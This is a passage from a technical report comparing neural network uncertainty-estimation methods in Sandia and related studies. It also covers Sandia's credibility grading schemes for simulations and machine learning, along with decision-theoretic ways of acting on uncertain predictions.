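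*Comparing the quality of neural network uncertainty estimates for classification problems* (Ries, Baiyasi and colleagues, 2023) extended the comparison to five methods. Its five authors list Sandia departments for statistics, algorithms, machine intelligence and proliferation detection, not CCR, and Sandia's internal research fund paid for the work. They used a slightly stricter rule, counting a pixel as high confidence only if its whole 80% credible interval lay above 0.8 or below 0.2. The share of pixels that met this rule was 0.81 for MCMC, 0.78 for the bootstrap ensemble, 0.74 for Monte Carlo dropout, 0.71 for the deep ensemble and 0.27 for VI.

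The choice between MCMC and VI therefore changed the status of about 800,000 pixels. A larger set of confident predictions saves analysts more work, but it may also come from an overconfident method. VI's small set was surprising because treating the weights as independent usually makes VI too confident. The image was not enough to determine which method was right, because the simulator records which pixels contain part of a disc, but not the probability that a pixel with a given spectrum contains one.

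### A test with known probabilities

Ries and colleagues therefore made up a problem in which they knew the exact probability of each class at every point, because they had chosen the distributions themselves. They drew points from two equally likely clusters in a plane, then distorted the plane into a spiral. They generated 100 data sets, trained every method on each one, and computed 90% intervals. The networks had two hidden layers of ten units. Dropout used 100 predictions from one network, to match the size of the ensembles. They also included a Gaussian process for comparison.

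| Method | Coverage (target 0.90) | Average width | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network, MCMC | 0.91 | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| Bootstrap ensemble | 0.84 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.67 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Bayesian network, VI | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.08 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.48 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Gaussian process | 0.98 | 0.36 | 0.05 |

The deep ensemble did as well as MCMC on ECE, even though more than half of its intervals missed the true probability. Its probabilities were about right on average, but its intervals were too narrow. If the errors are roughly normal and centered on zero, raising coverage from 0.48 to 0.90 would require intervals about 2.6 times as wide, or 0.23, which is almost the same as MCMC's width.

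VI had the widest intervals of any network but still missed 41% of the true probabilities, so many of its intervals were in the wrong place and widening them would not have been enough. Its results were also the least stable, with coverage varying by about 0.17 from one data set to another. Ries and colleagues think other software or another version of VI might do better.

In *Comparing the Quality of Neural Network Uncertainty Estimates for Classification Problems* (2022), Ries, Michalenko and colleagues attribute the deep ensemble's failure to its design, in which only the starting weights vary. A bootstrap ensemble also varies the data and takes no more computation, so they prefer it when MCMC is too slow. Their scoring may have widened the gap between the methods. According to the study's slides, they averaged over a grid of points covering the whole input space, so regions without training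 data counted as much as regions with plenty. This could have hurt the deep ensemble's score, because its intervals widened too slowly away from the training data.

The bootstrap's good result also depends on the size of the network. In an earlier version of the study, Ries and colleagues used three layers with 2 to 40 units each. The bootstrap reached 90% coverage with five units per layer, but its coverage fell as the networks grew. MCMC maintained the target coverage with five or more units, but its intervals eventually became too wide to be useful. The Gaussian process had about 75% coverage in that version and 98% in the later one, so the comparison method was also sensitive to the setup.

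### The same methods on a regression problem

The earlier version also had a regression test, which the published paper leaves out. The data came from a fourth-degree polynomial with random noise of standard deviation 1. The researchers removed a block of points from the middle of the range to see what each method would do in the gap. For reference, they fitted a polynomial of the correct form by least squares, and its 90% intervals had the right coverage inside and outside the gap.

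With ten or more hidden units, MCMC's intervals covered more than 90% of the points in the gap, but they were very wide. With 40 units their average width was 27.4, when the noise alone would require about 3.3. VI's band was too narrow in the gap. It was about as wide there as where there were plenty of data, so an engineer could not have told from the band where the data ended.

Both ensembles had extremely low coverage, even on their training points. Ries and colleagues expected this of the deep ensemble but not of the bootstrap. Coverage was probably low because the intervals left out the noise. They had to contain noisy observations, yet they were narrower than those of the polynomial with the correct form. The paper specifies a noise term for the Bayesian networks but none for the ensembles. The bootstrap did well in the two-class problem, where the intervals only had to contain a probability,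 which has no noise. If this explanation is right, adding the noise variance to the disagreement between networks, as in the fire example, would have corrected much of the error near the data, though not necessarily in the gap.

All of this evidence comes from simulated data and very small networks. The two-class network had 151 parameters, compared with 264,193 in the tests by Rushdi and colleagues. The published coverage figures come from a single two-dimensional problem. Ries and colleagues acknowledge that their data and models are simple, but they don't expect the problems to disappear in more complex ones. That expectation is reasonable for VI's training difficulties but less certain for the gap between the two kinds of ensemble, which should shrink when data are plentiful because resampling a large data set changes it little.

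### Earthquakes and quarry blasts

Another Sandia group had similar results with seismic data. Analysts who monitor for nuclear explosions need to distinguish earthquakes from blasts, and they can't pick out the mistakes of an overconfident classifier. For *Assessing the Limits of Predictive Uncertainty in Seismic Event Discrimination* (2022), Garcia, Linville and Catanach trained small networks to separate earthquakes from quarry blasts, using seismic data reduced to two dimensions. An ordinary network was 95% accurate. With VI, accuracy was 92% or 88%, depending on the prior, and with MCMC it was 99%. Training took six hours with MCMC and one hour with VI.

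These figures measure only accuracy. The slides report neither coverage nor ECE, so the evidence on the quality of the uncertainty is visual. The MCMC network made confident predictions only where there were data, while the VI network also made them in empty regions, even with a wider prior. VI had the same fault in the gap of the regression test. For a larger network that used spectrograms, the group made only the final layers Bayesian, because a fully Bayesian network would have been too complex. Its accuracy was about the same as the ordinary network's.

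Two of the three researchers later reached a less favorable conclusion about Bayesian methods. In *Exploring Data Set Bias and Decision Support with Predictive Uncertainty*, Linville, Garcia and Vieceli found that computationally intensive Bayesian approximations did no better than simple ensembles at classifying seismic events. They also found that training one network on several earthquake catalogs at once could hide bias in the data and make the uncertainty estimates less reliable, with little gain in performance.

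### Studies that favor ensembles

Two 2025 studies from outside Sandia also supported deep ensembles. One is *Beyond Accuracy*, by Hinds, Koermer and Geyer (2025) of Los Alamos, another US nuclear weapons laboratory. Their networks estimate the amounts of nine oxides in a rock from the light it gives off when the Mars rover Curiosity fires a laser at it. The researchers trained the networks on laboratory samples of known composition and tested them on 48 others. They started with an ensemble of 30 networks but kept only 11, because the rest predicted only a constant.

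They compared the ensemble with VI and with a Laplace approximation, which fits a normal distribution around the best-fit weights, here only those of the last layer. On average, the 95% intervals covered 99% of the measured values for the ensemble, 96% for Laplace and 95% for VI. The ensemble had the widest intervals, which look too wide on average, but for potassium oxide they covered 98% of the values, compared with 87% for Laplace and 80% for VI.

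Hinds and colleagues used the interval score, which penalizes both wide intervals and intervals that miss the true value. The score is the interval's width, plus 2/α times the distance from the true value to the nearest endpoint if the value falls outside the interval. For 95% intervals, α is 0.05, so each unit of distance adds 40 to the score. The ensemble had the lowest (best) average score at 5.56, followed by Laplace at 6.18 and VI at 6.70.

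Good coverage of measured values does not prove that the epistemic uncertainty is right. The Laplace method's overall coverage was on target even though its epistemic uncertainty was close to zero, because the intervals also include measurement noise and the noise term was wide enough by itself. The ensemble's epistemic uncertainty carried some information, since it tended to be larger where the errors were larger and made up more of the total on spectra from Mars than on the laboratory samples. The study could not check whether the increase on Mars was the right size, because nobody knows the true composition of most Martian targets.

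*Bayesian Neural Networks versus Deep Ensembles for Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), by Farris, Artrith and colleagues in Barcelona, Terrassa and Utrecht, studies networks that stand in for quantum-mechanical calculations of the energy of a group of atoms. These networks are closer to the surrogates that Dakota users build. The paper compares an ensemble of five networks with two versions of VI on 7,815 structures of titanium dioxide. With the full training set, the ensemble's average error was 6 thousandths of an electronvolt per atom, compared with 21 thousandths for both versions of VI.

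With a fifth of the data, the ensemble was also best at indicating which predictions were likely to be wrong. The rank correlation between stated uncertainty and actual error was 0.45 for the ensemble, and 0.28 and 0.19 for two versions of VI. But the VI version with the lowest correlation had the best calibration. The typical gap between its stated and actual coverage, over many interval levels, was 0.05, compared with 0.20 for the ensemble.

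Despite that good score, the same VI version made some very large errors. Its root-mean-square error was 466 thousandths of an electronvolt, but its average stated standard deviation was only 45. The calibration measure does not reflect this gap because it counts how many true values fall outside the intervals, not how far outside they are. The ensemble had the same problem, with an error of 291 and a stated standard deviation of 46. It was the better method in most respects, but an engineer still could not have taken its error bars literally.

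The two studies contradict the ranking by Ries and colleagues less than they first appear to. Neither tested MCMC or a bootstrap ensemble, the two methods that did best in the two-class problem. Both mainly found that deep ensembles beat VI, which had also done poorly at Sandia. They also measured different things. Hinds and colleagues tested intervals that included noise, and Farris and colleagues gave much of the weight to accuracy and to how well the uncertainty ranked the errors. A deep ensemble can do well on both while its intervals for a class probability are far too narrow. Ranking the errors well may be enough for an engineer choosing where to run the next simulation, but an engineer who needs a failure probability also needs intervals of the right width.

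The studies disagree about whether an ensemble becomes less certain on unfamiliar inputs. The Norwegian study *Calibrated and uncertain?* (Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser, 2025) compared four neural network methods, including an ensemble and dropout, with two other methods on artificial two-class data with known probabilities. All six were reasonably well calibrated where there were data. Far from the data, the ensemble's uncertainty was close to zero, and none of the neural network methods consistently became less certain.

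Whether the networks predict a quantity or a class may explain the difference from the Mars study. Both studies used networks built from units whose output is zero up to a threshold and a straight line beyond it. Far from the training data, the output of such a network also follows a straight line. When the networks predict a quantity, their lines have different slopes, so their disagreement grows with distance from the data. A classifier converts that output into a probability, which approaches 0 or 1 as the line continues. If all the networks' outputs move toward the same class, their predictions become almost identical, and adding more networks to the ensemble would not help.

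## Using uncertainty estimates in the case for relying on a model

Even if a network's intervals pass a coverage test, an engineer still has to decide whether to act on its predictions. Sandia's researchers treat this as a question of credibility, meaning the documented technical evidence for believing a model's predictions in a given use. Erin Acquesta's *Evaluating a Credibility Technical Basis Towards Trusted AI for High Consequence Applications* (2024) distinguishes credibility from trust, which is a decision maker's state of mind and can exist without such evidence.

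Sandia's argument for demanding this evidence starts from its reliability requirements. *Artificial Intelligence for Scientific and High Performance Computing at Sandia* (Feddema, 2020) reports that the laboratory typically designs to "five 9's" of reliability, or one failure in 100,000. Establishing that with 95% confidence would take about 300,000 tests without a failure, by the same arithmetic as in the fire example. Sandia seldom has anything like that much data. *Sandia's Trusted Artificial Intelligence Strategic Initiative* (Feddema, 2021) describes the volume of data for detecting counterfeit or aging parts as "very low", with no physical model to make up for it. Models must also extrapolate to conditions that nobody has tested. An engineer therefore can't rely on a network's track record, and needs a stated uncertainty for each prediction and evidence that the uncertainty is right.

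The premises support that conclusion, but they also imply that the evidence is hard to get. When data are sparse, there are few cases for measuring coverage, and those cases come from familiar conditions. This is a good reason to look for other evidence too, such as checks on the software and the physics.

### Grading the evidence

Sandia already had a scheme for grading such evidence for physics simulations. Oberkampf, Pilch and Trucano (2007), in *Predictive Capability Maturity Model for Computational Modeling and Simulation*, proposed grading a simulation from level 0 to level 3 on each of six elements. The Predictive Capability Maturity Model (PCMM) covers:

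- representation and geometric fidelity, or how closely the model matches the real object's shape and parts
- physics and material model fidelity
- code verification, which looks for bugs and faulty algorithms
- solution verification, which looks for numerical error and human mistakes in a particular run
- validation, or comparison with experiments
- UQ and sensitivity analysis

The level a project needs depends on how serious the decision is and how much it relies on the simulation. For the UQ element, the levels are:

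| Level | Typical use | What the UQ element requires |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Early scoping studies | Judgment, single-valued runs and perhaps a few informal "what if" runs |
| 1 | Design support | Uncertainties carried through the model without separating aleatoric from epistemic; informal sensitivity studies; many strong assumptions |
| 2 | Support for qualifying hardware | The two kinds kept apart in inputs and results; measured sensitivity to most parameters; estimated sampling and approximation errors; some peer review |
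| 3 | Certification | Comprehensive treatment of both kinds, including the effect of extrapolation; sensitivity to the model's form as well as its parameters; small numerical errors; no significant assumptions; independent peer review |

A Dakota study that gives every input a normal distribution and ignores correlations would be at about level 1. A nested study with interval inputs in the outer loop meets the level 2 requirement to separate the two kinds of uncertainty. It would be very hard for a Bayesian neural network to reach level 3, because the prior on its weights is a significant assumption that nobody can check directly.

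Oberkampf and colleagues also cap the UQ grade at two levels above the lower of the two verification grades, so even an excellent uncertainty study can't get above level 2 if nobody has estimated the numerical error. They advise against averaging the six grades, comparing it to calculating a chain's strength from the average strength of its links. For managers who insist on a summary, they recommend giving the minimum, the average and the maximum.

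The grades measure how thorough the work was, not how accurate the predictions are. A deep ensemble meets the level 2 requirement to separate noise from disagreement between networks, but more than half of its intervals missed the true probability in the two-class test by Ries and colleagues. A high UQ grade should therefore be accompanied by a coverage test.

### A version for machine learning

The original scheme is a poor fit for neural networks. Oberkampf and colleagues put any model that is purely a statistical fit to experimental data at level 0 for physics, however well it predicts. Sandia News' *Ensure machine learning results are accurate* describes a version for SciML with six new or adapted elements:

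- **Data representation:** whether the data for training and testing represent the population of interest.
- **Domain awareness:** which physical phenomena the model has to preserve, and whether it does.
- **Code correctness:** whether the team can assure the quality of the software.
- **Explainability:** whether the people who use the results can get an explanation of them.
- **Validation:** whether predictions agree with true values left out of training.
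- **UQ:** which sources of uncertainty the team can reduce and which it can't.

Putting data first makes sense because a network learns whatever its training examples contain. Explainability is a weaker substitute for solution verification, because a plausible explanation of a network's output would not measure the network's own form of numerical error, such as when training stops at a poor fit. Acquesta's version keeps code and solution checks together as one element, which Acquesta calls one of the hardest to define. In theory a large enough network can approximate almost any function, but training may not find the right weights.

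The explainability element still needed agreed standards in 2024. Goode, Acquesta and colleagues drafted four maturity levels for it in *A Framework for Evaluating the Maturity Level of Machine Learning Explanations* (2024). At the top level, a team that uses a black-box model must rigorously justify choosing it over a simpler one, and reviewers from outside the institution must examine the explanations.

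Acquesta also lists four questions that UQ does not answer: whether the model solves the right problem, whether it represents the important physics, whether the code has bugs, and how large the numerical errors are. Suppose the fire simulation leaves out a burning cable next to the electronic component. Every network trained on the simulation would miss the extra heat, and someone would have to find the omission by reviewing the physics or running an experiment.

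A network can also correct a physics model that is known to be incomplete. Acquesta's example is an epidemic model in which a network supplies the missing terms. The correction can reduce the error in the model's form, but it adds uncertainty about the network's weights, architecture and training. The analyst has to combine these with the uncertainty in the original equations.

### Classifying signals from the stockpile

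CCR tried out these ideas on stockpile surveillance, the program that checks weapons for signs of aging and defects. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Credibility in Scientific Machine Learning* (2021), the team worked with waveforms, the signals that components produce in nondestructive tests. It planned to train a classifier on labeled waveforms, find the features that best separate the classes, and split the uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts. The split would help the team judge whether more signals were worth collecting.

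*The ASC Advanced Machine Learning Initiative at Sandia National Laboratories* (Oldfield and Feddema, 2021) reports that in the project's first year, the team saw a need for a more general credibility framework and postponed documenting the evidence for component assessment until the following year. *AI for Security* (Oldfield, 2022) still listed integration into Dakota as a target. These accounts describe what Sandia wanted from the classifier but give no accuracy or coverage figures to show how well it worked.

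### Adding the costs of errors

An uncertainty estimate affects a decision only through the consequences of being wrong. Field and Darling (2022), in *A Decision Theoretic Approach To Optimizing Machine Learning Decisions with Prediction Uncertainty*, worked this out for a classifier that decides whether to block a web address. In their made-up cost table, allowing a malicious site costs 20, blocking a harmless one costs 5, blocking a malicious one costs 1, and allowing a harmless one costs nothing. If p is the probability that the site is harmless, the expected costs are

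allow: 20(1 − p)

block: 5p + (1 − p)

Allowing the site is better only if p is at least 19/24, or about 0.79. At p = 0.6, an ordinary classifier would call the site harmless, but allowing it has an expected loss of 8, compared with 3.4 for blocking it.

To include uncertainty, Field and Darling train many classifiers on bootstrap samples and look at the whole set of predictions for each address. Two checks determine whether the model should decide at all. The minimum prediction deviation is

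MPD = minᵢ √E[(1 − Qᵢ)²]

where Qᵢ is the probability that a classifier gives to class i, and E is the average over the classifiers. It is zero if all of them are certain of the same class and about 0.71 if half are certain of each. The other check, the local outlier factor, compares how densely the training data surround the new input with how densely they surround its neighbors. If either number exceeds a limit set by the decision maker, the model takes no action.

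If the input passes both checks, the method uses the share of classifiers that favor each class as that class's probability, which can give the wrong expected cost. For example, if every classifier gives a site a 0.6 probability of being harmless, they all vote "harmless", and the expected cost of allowing it appears to be zero instead of 8. The MPD here is 0.4, so a limit below 0.4 would catch the error. Using the average probability would avoid the problem, because expected cost depends only on that average.

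The project's test on web addresses nevertheless had good results. Field, Darling and colleagues (2022), in *Decision Science for Machine Learning (DeSciML)*, compared four approaches:

| Approach | Accuracy | Malicious sites allowed | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 90.6% | 1,221 | $3.10 |
| Classifier trained with error costs | 79.4% | 185 | $0.65 |
| Expected cost, no uncertainty | 84.4% | 309 | $0.40 |
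| Expected cost with uncertainty | 98.5% | 249 | $0.23 |

Most of the savings came from considering costs, which reduced the average loss from $3.10 to $0.40. Including uncertainty saved another $0.17. The slides don't give the number of addresses or the costs behind these averages, so it is hard to tell how well the result would apply to another problem. Boada, Darling and Bickel (2022), in *Value of Uncertainty Reduction*, point out that real costs are hard to define, since a malicious address may cause anything from a minor nuisance to millions of dollars in losses.

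In many Sandia applications, a third option is to refer the case to a human analyst. Suppose a network searches images for targets, and the loss is 20 for a miss, 1 for a false alarm, and 0.5 for a referral, assuming the analyst is always right. If π is the probability of a target, the expected loss is 20π for clearing the image and 1 − π for raising an alarm. Clearing has a lower expected loss than referral only if π is below 0.025, and raising an alarm does only if π is above 0.5.

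Now suppose the network gives an interval for π from 0.01 to 0.15. An alarm is clearly wrong, but the interval alone doesn't settle whether to clear the image or refer it. At 0.01, clearing has an expected loss of 0.2, which is 0.3 less than referral. At 0.15, its expected loss is 3, which is 2.5 more than referral. If the analyst trusts the full distribution behind the interval, the choice depends on its mean, and a mean of 0.06 would favor referral. Without that trust, referral is still the cautious choice, because its expected loss is at most 0.3 more than that of clearing.

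An interval from 0.01 to 0.02 would appear to justify clearing the image. But if it came from a method as overconfident as the deep ensemble in the two-class test, it should be about 2.6 times as wide, or roughly 0.002 to 0.028. That range includes 0.025, where the decision changes, so it would no longer justify clearing the image. Good coverage on average isn't enough either, because the method could still do badly near 0.025. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) calls the relationship between guarantees of average coverage and decision makers' goals "murky".

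### Sixteen recommendations for scientific machine learning

The most detailed guidance on building a case for a SciML model comes from John Jakeman, of Sandia's optimization and UQ group, and three university researchers. Jakeman, Barba and colleagues (2025), in *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning*, make 16 recommendations in four groups:

| Group | Recommendations |
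|---|---|
| Problem definition | State prior knowledge and the model's purpose; specify the conditions for verification, calibration, validation and use; choose the quantities to predict; choose and document the model structure |
| Verification | Test the code on idealized problems; test accuracy on realistic benchmarks |
| Validation | Calibrate probabilistically; validate against the needs of the purpose; quantify prediction uncertainty |
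| Continuous credibility building | Document the data; document data processing; measure sensitivity to training choices; document how the team chose settings such as network size; test the software and make results reproducible; compare with alternatives; explain how the model predicts |

Jakeman and colleagues use the running example of a network that predicts how fast a Greenland glacier flows from the thickness of its ice and the friction beneath it. Training fits the network's weights to simulation results. Calibration then keeps the weights fixed and searches for the friction values that make the network's predictions match measured surface speeds. They recommend Bayesian calibration for this step.

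Validation then requires measurements that the team used for neither training nor calibration. For the glacier, these could be recent changes in the line where the ice leaves the ground and begins to float. Cross-validation is not a substitute, because it tests the network on data like its training data. The people who will use the predictions have to decide how much error is acceptable for their purpose.

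Even a validated model may have to predict something that no experiment covers, such as the glacier's mass in 2100. Jakeman and colleagues therefore want every source of uncertainty carried through to that prediction. These sources include inexact inputs and parameters, numerical error, the limited training sample, training that stops at a poor solution, and error in the model's structure. They warn that a single measure, such as a Gaussian process's variance, is usually not enough.

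By this standard, an ensemble of either kind covers only part of the uncertainty, because its spread does not measure how far the simulation that supplied the training data is from reality. Jakeman and colleagues acknowledge that structural error is hard to quantify. Researchers have made progress in quantifying it for models that put an uncertain component inside reliable physical equations, but models learned entirely from data still need significant research.

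Their recommendation to compare with alternatives addresses a common weakness in the field. They cite a review of 76 papers on machine learning for fluid equations, 79% of which relied on weak comparisons to claim that they beat standard methods. For a Dakota user, a fair comparison would include a Gaussian process and a polynomial, and would count the computing time for the training runs.

### Objections to the argument

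A network may give a confident answer on an input unlike anything in its training data. Field and Darling propose detecting such inputs separately and taking no action on them. In their demonstration with 200 normal points and 20 outliers, the detector missed 3 outliers and wrongly flagged 5 normal points. A larger difficulty is that Sandia needs models that extrapolate. Rejecting every unfamiliar input makes the network safer but prevents engineers from using it to extrapolate. The evidence for relying on an extrapolation has to come from physics that engineers have reason to believe still holds.

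Adversaries are a harder problem because they can choose the inputs. Coverage is an average over test cases, so it is a poor guide to cases that someone has selected to make the network fail. If a detector misses one target in a thousand, an opponent who learns what the missed targets have in common can make all its targets look that way. Feddema notes that an adversary may also save its distinctive tactics for war, so no test set would include them. Sandia's Trusted AI initiative funded separate work on detecting tampering in streams of data. Tamper detection can supplement an uncertainty estimate, but neither can guarantee that a new tactic will trigger a warning.

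The model may also have the wrong form, in which case all the networks in an ensemble can share the same error. Oberkampf and colleagues suggest comparing competing models of the same process, ideally including a more detailed and reliable one. This works if the better model exists and the team has the resources to run it. If all the available models leave out the same physics, they can agree and still be wrong, and only a relevant experiment is likely to reveal the problem.

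Barbedienne, Lanugue and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* that the PCMM applies mainly to three-dimensional models, relies largely on what teams report about their own work, and assesses models one at a time. They work at several companies and at a French research institute that has its own credibility questionnaire, but they make the last two criticisms of that questionnaire too.

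The complaint about three-dimensional models has limited force because the 2007 report already explained how to judge the representation of electrical circuits, and Sandia's machine learning version replaces geometry with data. Independent review at level 3 partly addresses the concern about self-reporting, but the requirements are weaker at lower levels, and reviewers may depend on the evidence the team gives them.

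The PCMM doesn't adequately address the criticism about combined models. Small errors in several individually credible models can add up to a large error. The minimum, average and maximum grades would not reveal this, because they don't describe how errors pass from one model to the next. Bergel and colleagues had to run full simulations to measure such errors in their steel bar.

### From a certification goal to current projects

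In 2020, Feddema announced a five-year Trusted AI research initiative with UQ as one of its five research areas. The 2021 roadmap ran through fiscal year 2025. In May 2024, Acquesta described the five-year goal as moving "towards a trusted AI certification process". The machine learning version of the PCMM could have supplied the criteria, but in August 2024 Goode and colleagues were still asking for feedback on their draft levels for explainability. *Evaluating the Maturity Level of Scientific Machine Learning Explainability*, a Sandia National Laboratories conference poster from February 2025, continued the work on those levels. It is unclear whether Sandia later established a certification process.

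Another Sandia researcher, Steinmetz (2024), developed a separate scheme for AI systems in general. *Trust Maturity Model for AI Systems* grades them on seven qualities, including robustness, security and usability. To reach the top level for performance, a team must have high confidence in both the system's accuracy and its uncertainty. High confidence in accuracy alone earns the level below.

Sandia's recent public statements about AI emphasize speed. Sandia Lab News' *Early-career engineers leading an AI project for nuclear deterrence* (2026) describes a project to support the laboratory's digital engineering program, which aims to deliver products faster without reducing quality. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, funds the project. Another Sandia Lab News story reports that the agency also funds about nine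 AI projects for nuclear security at Sandia, and quotes a nuclear deterrence director as saying that "not taking a risk is a risk". News stories like these would rarely describe an uncertainty analysis, so they are weak evidence about whether the projects include one.

Such an analysis would be useful, for example, for a system that finds tiny defects in ceramic parts for nuclear deterrence, described in D2P Magazine's *AI's Eyes to Help with Component Inspections*. A missed crack and a needlessly rejected part have very different consequences, and an inspector can examine the doubtful cases.
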